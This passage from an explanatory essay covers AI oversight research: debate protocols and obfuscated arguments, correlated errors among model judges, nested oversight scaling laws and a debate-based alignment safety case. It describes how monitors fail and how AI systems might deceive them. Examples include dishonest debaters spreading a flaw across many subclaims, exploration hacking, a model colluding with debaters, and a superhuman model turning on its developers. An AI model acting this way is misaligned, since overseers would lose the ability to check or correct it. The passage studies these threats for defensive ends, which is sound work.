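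Random checking doesn't help much with an argument like this. If one of 1,000 leaves is false, a debate that follows a random path has a 0.1% chance of reaching it. The civil servant would need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of seeing the false leaf at least once, but only 1,000 checks to read every leaf. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust an argument only if they could have found its flaws by following random branches. Such an argument has to be short, or robust enough that it fails only if many steps are wrong.

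The evidence for this problem is qualitative. As far as the researchers could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, but they did not report how often the arguments fooled judges. Barnes told a reader that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier on theoretical grounds. The experiments provided evidence that dishonest human debaters could often use the tactic in ordinary language, in a way that seemed hard to tell from honest argument. The researchers took this as a sign that the tactic might be fairly general, but they had tried it only on physics.

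Amplification has a version of the problem too, which Barnes described under *Debate update* as a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer. Someone looking at the final answer can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking all of it.

### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to give up recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) developed a protocol in which a debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge, and the opponent looks for a faulty step. Since the whole argument is written down, no debater can rely on unstated steps. The method is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need only a limited amount of computation.

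The drawback is that the model has to write out the whole tree. For the ministry's tree, it would have to produce all 1,000 leaves, even though the judge might need to check only one. A model that reaches its answer through a shortcut may take far less time to find the answer than to explain it in steps a person can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the explanation can be too long for the model to produce, even when its own computation is short. Researchers who want to use such shortcuts therefore have to return to following one path through the tree, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

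### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol that keeps the recursion but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue, a choice the opponent made in earlier versions.

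The fullest account is by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Let *d* be the number of levels in the tree, *q* the number of subclaims at each split, and *r* a number below 1 that sets how fast the stakes rise. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns *r*^(*d*+1).
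2. In round *k*, which counts down from *d*, the prover says whether the estimator's probability *p* for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. The prover also splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one of these combinations. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand then says whether the current claim would be true in that case. Write *v* = 1 if it would be true and *v* = 0 if not.
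5. The prover earns *r*^*k* × *s* × (*v* − *p*), where *s* is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right".
6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new *p*.
7. At the leaf, a person decides whether the claim is true. The payoff follows the same formula, with the person's answer as *v* and a stake of 1.

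The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The middle rounds test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. If it gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, a prover who said "too low" earns *r*^*k* × 0.5 on average. The stakes rise in each round, so a prover who catches an inconsistency in a late round can recover any earlier losses.

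The ministry's tree shows how this defeats an obfuscated argument. Suppose each claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are, and the main claim is false because of one false leaf that neither model can locate. The estimator assigns the main claim a probability of 0. It then estimates that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so it assigns each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing. One level down, the probability is 99%, and at the leaf it is 99.9%. If the prover challenges this last figure as too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so its average gain is zero.

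The estimator only had to be appropriately uncertain about which leaf was false. The prover didn't know either, so it could not profit from that uncertainty.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest provers. Its stability parameter ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims, and the protocol sets *r* = 1/ρ.

- **Completeness:** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable enough, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does.
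- **Soundness:** For every prover strategy, there is an estimator strategy that limits the prover's average payoff to *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *c* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small error. This holds even if the prover's argument is obfuscated or unstable.

A prover that is right about 70% of questions can therefore get at most 70% of the honest payoff, plus η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, for suitable questions, training produces a prover that is almost always right if it reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. In practice, developers would update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it. They could also monitor the prover's average payoff, since a payoff below the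 honest level would show that training had failed.

The soundness proof constructs the estimator's strategy gradually, starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever a test based on the prover's abilities can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to counter that test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test works, so the prover can no longer find errors to bet on.

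Nobody could run this procedure on a real problem, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but training would still have to find it. The size is modest only if each claim has few subclaims, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per claim. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten. The proof also allows the estimator to use the prover's abilities. A much stronger model that had deliberately planted a flaw as the prover might know where the flaw was when the estimator did not, and the theorem would not cover that case.

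### Why the argument has to be stable

An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If a claim is true only when all ten of its subclaims are true, ρ is 10, because ten 1% chances of error can add up to a 10% chance. Suppose instead that a claim is true when more than five of its ten subclaims are true, and that eight are. The answers to at least three of those eight would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 8/3, or about 2.7.

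Suppose now that the main claim in the obfuscation example is true and every leaf is correct, but a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The honest prover knows that 99.9% is too low and says so, but gains only 0.001. When a claim rests on a majority, the estimator has to understate the probabilities by much more to remain consistent. The table shows how far below the truth the estimator's probability for the claim the prover follows must be, if every claim on the path has the same structure.

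| Level | All ten subclaims must be true | More than five must be true, and eight are |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | 1 | 1 |
| First split | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Second split | 0.01 | 0.141 |
| Leaf | 0.001 | 0.053 |

With ρ set to 8/3, an estimator that admits the truth at the start loses about 0.02. It would lose 0.053 by lying about the majority argument but only 0.001 by lying about the other one, so it does better by being honest in the first case and lying in the second. When it lies, the honest prover earns too little to be distinguished from a dishonest one.

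Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this failure because it errs on the side of safety. The protocol may reject a true conclusion that the prover can support only with an unstable argument, but an unstable argument does not help a dishonest prover. They also think people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. Arguments based on evidence from many studies are often stable, but one false step can ruin a mathematical proof, so the researchers suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument.

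The screening report is unstable because swapping one table reverses its conclusion. To make a stable argument, the AI system would need several independent sources for the mortality figures, so that an error in one would not reverse the conclusion. We do not yet know whether enough important questions have such evidence, but a safety case based on this protocol has to assume that they do.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes was impressed by the formal work but doubted that it should much change people's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as telling long honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. On her reading, the stability condition excludes many of the honest arguments she had hoped to save. The theorem is still an advance, because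 it gives a precise condition under which a judge need not reject a long argument and shows how to reward the prover for meeting it.

An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others). The 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability.

### Sampling according to sensitivity

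Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, developed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It relies on a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, which turns out to be the same as the stability parameter ρ. In each round:

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. These answers must imply what the prover said about the claim itself, or the prover loses.
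2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the result is above the agreed limit ρ, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more, and the next round is about that subclaim.

At the leaf, the prover wins if a person agrees with its answer.

To calculate the sensitivity, the opponent gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if the prover were wrong about all of them must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that meets this condition, and the weights also determine the probabilities for the random choice. In the majority example, each of the eight subclaims that the prover calls true gets a weight of 1/3, for a total of 8/3. If the conclusion is false, at least three of the eight must be false,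 so a random choice among them finds a false one at least 3/8 of the time.

Over three levels, this gives at least a 5% chance of catching a false main claim in a single debate. Since an honest prover with a suitable argument never loses, one loss shows that something is wrong. The ministry would need 56 debates, each ending in one human judgement, for a 95% chance of catching the error. When all ten subclaims must be true at every level, the chance per debate falls to 0.1%, and sampling is again no better than reading every leaf.

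The new protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question, whereas the earlier protocol's applies only to an average over many questions and could still let a prover be rewarded for being wrong about a few. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both players, meaning it is best whatever the other player does, while in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy depends in a complicated way on the prover's. Li and colleagues expect the new equilibrium to be easier to reach in training.

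They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, reliable checking requires a number of human judgements proportional to ρ^*d*. For the majority example, being right 95% of the time takes at least 17 judgements, even with an honest opponent helping the judge. The new protocol's 56 is just over three times that lower bound. The proof treats human judgement as a black box that a protocol can learn about only by asking questions, and it assumes every leaf has a different question.

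Within that model, this result largely confirms what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. Checking random branches can expose a flaw if the argument is robust; otherwise, the judge has to check nearly everything. The result also limits the advantage Christiano saw in debate. An opponent who knows where the error is can still go straight to it, but the guarantee has to hold even when the opponent doesn't know. In that case, the opponent helps by working out how the argument fits together and sampling from it sensibly.

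### Why separate tests would have missed the problem

A test of decomposition alone would probably not have revealed obfuscated arguments. In the 2018 amplification experiments, a hand-written program split the problems, so nobody was choosing subquestions to hide an error. On the question about *N*, a cooperative model would ask whether the fast test is valid and what result it gives, and would get the right answer. A researcher might notice that the model does badly on subquestions that are too hard for it, but would have no reason to look for a split that makes an easy question hard.

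A test of debate without task decomposition would have missed the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an error computationally intractable to find by spreading it over, say, 1,000 subclaims. The debater can't do this if both sides discuss a passage or a short solution as a whole, though the opponent may still fail to notice the error or explain it to the judge.

The failure appears only when the person or model splitting the question also gains by winning the argument. High scores on the two separate tests would therefore not rule out a combined system that a dishonest debater could defeat every time. This is a risk of dependent stages, since the judge sees only the leaf that the split and the search lead to. Measuring the combined system might also miss the problem if the researchers used cooperative models or debaters who had never learned the tactic. Barnes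 and Christiano's team found it because their dishonest debaters were trying to win under the full set of rules, and kept trying as the researchers closed loopholes.

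## When adding another check catches more errors

Combining debate with decomposition created a new way to fail, but using two methods together may also catch errors that either would miss alone. Leike made this argument in 2023 in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He writes that if either approach in the title worked perfectly, developers wouldn't need the other, but he expects them to need both in practice and lists eight ways to combine them.

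| Combination | How it works | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling, then generalization | People rate answers with AI help, and the strongest model learns from the ratings to score new answers | Dependent stages |
| Debate, then generalization | People judge debates, and the strongest model learns to extend their verdicts to new debates | Dependent stages |
| Decomposition, then generalization | A model splits tasks until they cannot be split further, and a scorer trained on human preferences judges the pieces | Dependent stages |
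| Generalization, then oversight | A strong model trained on weak human supervision takes part in an oversight procedure | Dependent stages |
| Oversight, then generalization | Developers train a model with scalable oversight, then apply weak-to-strong generalization to it | Dependent stages |
| Division of tasks | Oversight covers work that people can supervise, and generalization covers the rest | Routing |
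| Generalization as a test | A scorer trained by generalization evaluates a model trained with oversight | Redundant check |
| Oversight as a test | People with an AI assistant look for problems in a model trained by generalization | Redundant check |

The last column, which is not Leike's, shows that most of his combinations are chains of dependent stages, while his main argument for combining is about redundant checks.

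He treats each method as a test of whether a model's claims are consistent. The model's answer to a task should match the answer assembled from the task's parts, fit the model's own critiques, and stay the same when someone rephrases the question. Its claims should also agree with what researchers know about its inner workings. A model that passes every test either tells the truth or is "an incredibly consistent liar". Each added test means a model must be more capable to keep its lies consistent, so with enough tests, even the best models could not lie undetected.

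This argument applies better to deliberate lies than to honest mistakes. A model that misread the mortality table in the screening report might effortlessly repeat the wrong figure in its critique and in its answers to subquestions. Even against a lying model, a new test adds little if the skill that lets the model pass the existing tests also lets it pass the new one.

Leike also estimates what the methods could achieve together. He guesses that developers need to align models trained with up to 10,000 times the effective computing power of human-level ones. Weak-to-strong generalization might cover a factor of 10, and judging work being easier than doing it might cover another 10 to 100. That would leave a factor of 10 to 100 for scalable oversight. He calls the total a rough guess, and multiplying the factors works only if the methods' benefits don't overlap.

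He is least comfortable relying on generalization for tasks that nobody can check, which he calls a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably know when developers were taking that leap, which would make it a natural time to turn on them. He would rather use generalization where another method can check the result.

### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose the ministry checks every report with a critic, a decomposition and a debate, and rejects a report if any of the three flags it. Each check misses 20% of flawed reports. If their misses are independent, a flawed report gets past all three 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

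Now suppose that 10% of flawed reports contain an error that defeats all three, perhaps because the same model runs them all and lacks some piece of knowledge. To miss 20% overall, each method must miss one in nine of the remaining flawed reports. The share that all three miss is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

This is more than twelve times the independent figure, although each method's score is the same in both cases. A fourth check with the same weakness would lower the higher figure by only about 0.1 points.

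A less accurate check can therefore be the better addition. Two of the methods in this example jointly miss 11.1% of flawed reports, and adding the third lowers that to 10.1%. If the ministry instead added a check that missed half of all flawed reports, but independently of the other two, the joint miss rate would fall to 5.6%. A ranking by accuracy would put that check last. A redundant check only has to catch some errors that the others miss, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that a critic in a debate has to outperform the judge.

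Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 5% of sound reports, independently of the others, three methods together will flag 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3% of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are flawed. One method would catch 40 of the flawed reports and flag about 48 sound ones. All three would flag about 135 sound reports, and would catch nearly all 50 flawed ones if their misses were independent. With the shared weakness they would catch only 45, so the ministry would investigate almost 90 more sound reports to find five more flawed ones.

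The ministry could reduce false alarms by requiring two objections before it rejects a report. It would then reject only 0.7% of sound reports but miss 10.4% of flawed ones, even if the methods erred independently.

If three dependent stages each work 90% of the time and fail independently, all three work 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. Errors also build up across levels in prover-estimator debate, which is why it needs stable arguments. Shared failures make a chain of dependent stages more reliable, although they make redundant checks less reliable. If all three stages fail in the same cases, the chain works 90% of the time, and if their failures never coincide, it works only 70% of the time. A "layered" system could be either a chain or a set of redundant checks, so the label isn't enough to determine which calculation applies.

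### Whether models miss the same errors

The benefit of redundancy depends on how often checks fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this for language models. Raw agreement is misleading, because two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The researchers therefore compared observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

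similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean that their mistakes overlap more. The measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. If two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, they would both be wrong on 4% of questions with a score of 0 and on 12% with a score of 0.5.

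Goel and colleagues first tested whether model judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models without seeing an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to more similar models, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Using a different model as the judge may therefore not be enough to remove this bias.

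They then compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, using a second model as a check will help less just as the remaining errors become harder for people to find. But the evidence is correlational, and they did not test debate.

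Later studies of model judges found the same problem:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Its accuracy was 8 to 22 points below what independent judges would have achieved, and it did not meaningfully beat the best single judge.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. Passing cases from one kind to the other gained little.
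- *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

It's less clear whether using models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped substantially more when the models shared a developer or architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The 2025 paper's main analysis used multiple-choice questions and the 2026 paper used data on which of two answers people prefer, so the difference may come from the task.

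Models' errors overlap less with people's errors than with each other's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three people with Claude Sonnet and Gemini on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. If two checks each miss 20% of errors, both would miss about 10.6% of errors at the human-model correlation and 13.6% at the model-model correlation. Two independent checks would both miss only 4%, so people are still far from an independent check on models.

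In these studies, models or people answered questions or judged answers. None of the studies measured whether critique, decomposition and debate miss the same errors when the same model runs all three. The overlap in missed errors could be lower than between two models doing the same job, because a model that overlooks a swapped table while reading 120 pages might notice it when asked about that table alone. It could also be higher, because all three methods would draw on the same knowledge.

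### Debate joined to weak-to-strong generalization

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested one of the chains on Leike's list in a modified form. Their weak supervisor was the language model Qwen-7B, and their strong model was Qwen-14B:

1. Two copies of the strong model debate each question for three turns, defending opposite answers.
2. The researchers train four copies of the weak model on half of the questions, using the correct labels. Each copy also reads a debate about every question, and no two copies read the same debate.
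3. The four weak models label the other half of the questions, and the researchers average their predictions.
4. The strong model learns from those labels.

The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The table gives accuracy in percent on four sets of yes-or-no questions.

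| Model and training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Strong model, labels from one weak model without debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Strong model, labels from one weak model with debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Strong model, labels from four weak models reading the same debate | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
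| Strong model, labels from four weak models reading different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Strong model, correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

The full method raised PGR on every dataset, including from 44% to 76% on SciQ, a set of science questions. But the gap it had to close was small, so on SciQ one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 29 points of PGR. The full method gained only 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy over ordinary weak labels, and the paper gives no margins of error. The PGR of 70% on AnthropicHH means very little, because even the strong model trained on correct labels scored about the same as guessing.

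Most of these gains came from averaging four weak models that had read different debates. Adding a debate to a single weak model improved accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Lang and colleagues conclude that diversity among the debates was vital, which fits the arithmetic of redundant checks. But they did not test four weak models without debates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from averaging alone.

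Debate also beat two other ways of getting information from the strong model, scoring 92.6% on SciQ. Consultancy with an assigned answer scored 91.5%, and market-making, in which a model argues for whichever answer the weak supervisor had not picked, scored 91.6%. The debate figure includes the four weak models, and the paper doesn't say whether the alternatives had four as well. If they had only one, the fair comparison is with debate's score using one weak model, 91.7%, which is almost a tie. Longer debates lowered accuracy, apparently because the strong model struggled to process long transcripts.

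Goel and colleagues give a reason to use models from more than one family in this kind of chain. Across 12 pairs of weak and strong models on 15 tasks, the strong model gained more from the weak one's labels when the two made less similar mistakes. Part of the gain came from knowledge that the weak model had and the strong one lacked. On questions that the weak model got right but the strong model still got wrong after training on correct labels, the strong model scored 42% when trained on the weak model's labels instead.

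### How many levels of oversight

A chain can also repeat the same kind of oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would succeed.

They model each level as a game between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

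*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side odds of 10 to 1. An AI's rating in a particular game depends on its general ability. In the researchers' model, the rating stays flat until the AI can play the game at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps.

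The Guards have to win at every level, so their chance of success is the product of their chances at each one. Adding a level narrows the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but gives the Guards another level at which they can fail. The table applies the formula to a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. It assumes that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game to both sides. The left column gives the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general ability.

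| Guard's lead at equal ability | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |

Extra levels help only when the game favours the overseer. If two equally able models would have even chances, one level is best. Engels and colleagues prove that when the game very strongly favours the overseer, the best number of levels approaches the general gap multiplied by ln 10 / 400, or about 2.3 for a gap of 400 points and 11.5 for one of 2,000.

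The researchers then estimated ratings in four games. They measured general ability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The success rates below assume the best number of levels for a 400-point gap.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group of six players | 13.5% |
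| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play narrated by a third model | 9.4% |

These figures do not show that debate is the best oversight protocol, because the games have different tasks and different ways of winning. A judge who guesses would win half of the debates, so debate's 51.7% is barely above chance, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. To rank protocols in this framework, researchers would have to give each one the same task, such as finding the same set of backdoors, and the same chance of success by guessing.

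In Debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability on the main dataset, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained more from general ability than the overseer, although stronger attackers mainly wrote more working backdoors rather than ones that were harder to spot. The best number of levels of oversight grew with the ability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees in Debate, Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two levels were best over a middle range of gaps, and one level was best for larger gaps.

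The estimates also treat the levels as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between levels could compound or reduce errors in a real chain. They simulated only single levels, using models prompted to be deceptive, so the figures for whole chains are calculated rather than observed.

### Routing between people and models

People and models make partly different mistakes, so a developer might route cases between them. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call this hybridization. People and AI raters work separately, and the system chooses between their judgements based on the predicted reliability of each on that case. They distinguish this from rater assistance, in which a person sees an AI's critique or other help before giving a verdict.

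Their research group tested both on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater with a search engine checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that agreed. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the system used the majority verdict of human raters.

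On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. On the full set, the AI alone scored 87.7% and people alone scored 80.6%, but routing raised accuracy to 89.3%. Ranking the two and using only the better one would have left out the human judgements that improved the result. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that worked best on the same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

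They then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Showing them only its search results and quotations from sources kept the benefit without the harm. Routing with this evidence-only help reached 91.3%. A short debate, in which people read one AI case for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt, and people scored significantly lower with it than with the evidence alone. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

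Routing has worked less well on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions from eight datasets, including long documents, expert knowledge and the detection of deception. Routing scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so the system could not identify which questions to send to people.

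In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right where Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions. A router that always chose the right source would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 configurations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they used the test questions to pick the best routing rule for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Redundant checks don't require choosing between sources, because either one can hold back an answer, but they take more time and raise more false alarms.

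Xu and colleagues also tested a form of decomposition on the questions where the model was least confident. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks and left the subtasks it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual searches, but did not change on any of the three deception datasets. The researchers suggest that on the deception datasets the model created subtasks about the topic of a conversation, when the task was to decide whether someone in it was lying.

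Help from a model can also make people's errors more like the model's. In one condition of Shi and colleagues' study, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, with a reason for each. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on questions Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini split the questions into subtasks and filled in most of the answers, people's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused these differences. Xu and colleagues also found that people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions, not by overruling wrong ones.

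If the civil servant reads the critic's comments before the screening report, the ministry may have fewer separate checks than it thinks. Shi and colleagues propose asking people for their own judgement before showing them a model's advice, though they did not test this. The ministry could have her record a verdict before she reads the critic's comments. This would take her longer, but it would show the ministry which errors she catches that the critic misses.

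## Oversight protocols as evidence inside a safety case

So far the ministry has only had to decide whether to accept a single report. If it wants the AI system to write such reports routinely, it also needs grounds for thinking the system is safe enough for the job. A safety case sets out those grounds for a stated use, as a structured argument with evidence for each claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so the same system may qualify for one use and fail for another.

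### One claim split into many

A developer writes a safety case by decomposition, starting with the claim that the system is safe enough and splitting it into subclaims until there is evidence for each one. Each split needs a reason to think the subclaims establish the claim above them. The developer also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

The ministry's main claim might be that its staff can rely on the system's reports about screening. It could split this into three subclaims: the reports' conclusions are rarely wrong, staff catch most of the wrong ones, and the ministry can undo a bad decision before it harms many patients. One defeater for the second subclaim would be that staff had practised only on planted errors, which may be easier to spot than natural ones.

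The judge of a recursive debate follows one branch of the argument, but the reader of a safety case has to examine every branch, because one false subclaim can invalidate the conclusion. To guarantee 99% confidence in a case with four subclaims, the developer could allow each subclaim only a 0.25% chance of being false.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment safety cases have mostly been written after development, to show that a finished system is acceptable. A developer who starts that late may discover that a subclaim fails only after the design has become expensive to change.

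### A sketch with debate at its centre

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show if debate training supplied the main evidence. The four researchers, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, call it a sketch because many of its details are hypothetical and depend on future research.

The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Developers send it a question in an offline data centre, where it works for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the system advises developers but cannot run code, and it would need a separate safety argument. The developer has to defend four claims about the agent:

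1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

### Whether training has converged

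To defend the claim about equilibrium, the developer would first prove that two models with realistic computing power could play the game well, then show that further training brings little improvement. But training can also stall because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning of it.

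Debate scores alone can't show whether a debater is holding back, because they don't record moves that nobody tried. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Another suggestion is to draw many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a lower bound on how well the trained model should be able to perform.

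The researchers do not yet know how to get a reliable guarantee that models have explored properly, and they call this a major gap. They describe their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle as mostly a hunch, and leave the space for evidence blank. They also have no good evidence that ordinary training won't get stuck in a poor local equilibrium.

### Whether winning means being right

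Debate contributes most to the claim that a well-trained agent is usually correct. The developer can't check the agent's hardest answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure, *M*. *M* would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge assess every path. Running it would take far too much computation, and debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers with much less.

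The developer therefore has to show that debate matches *M*, and that *M* is usually right. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first claim, because *M* would find the hidden flaw and a debate might not. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate to solve this problem before the method's inventors had published it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved a theorem that supplies part of the missing evidence, but only for stable arguments.

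Whether *M* is usually right depends on the people whose judgement it uses, so no theorem about debate can show that it is. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones will not. The developer could check judges against known answers in mathematics, though their reliability may not carry over to questions without known answers. Training would also use a model that imitates the human judges, and that model might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

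Debate might fail even with perfect judges. Some truths, perhaps including which research directions are promising, may be knowable only through heuristics that a model has learned from many examples. A debater may be unable to turn that knowledge into a step-by-step argument. A false conclusion might also survive if a debater uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, because a judge who sees only the final subclaim would not notice the switch.

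### Whether the remaining errors are tolerable

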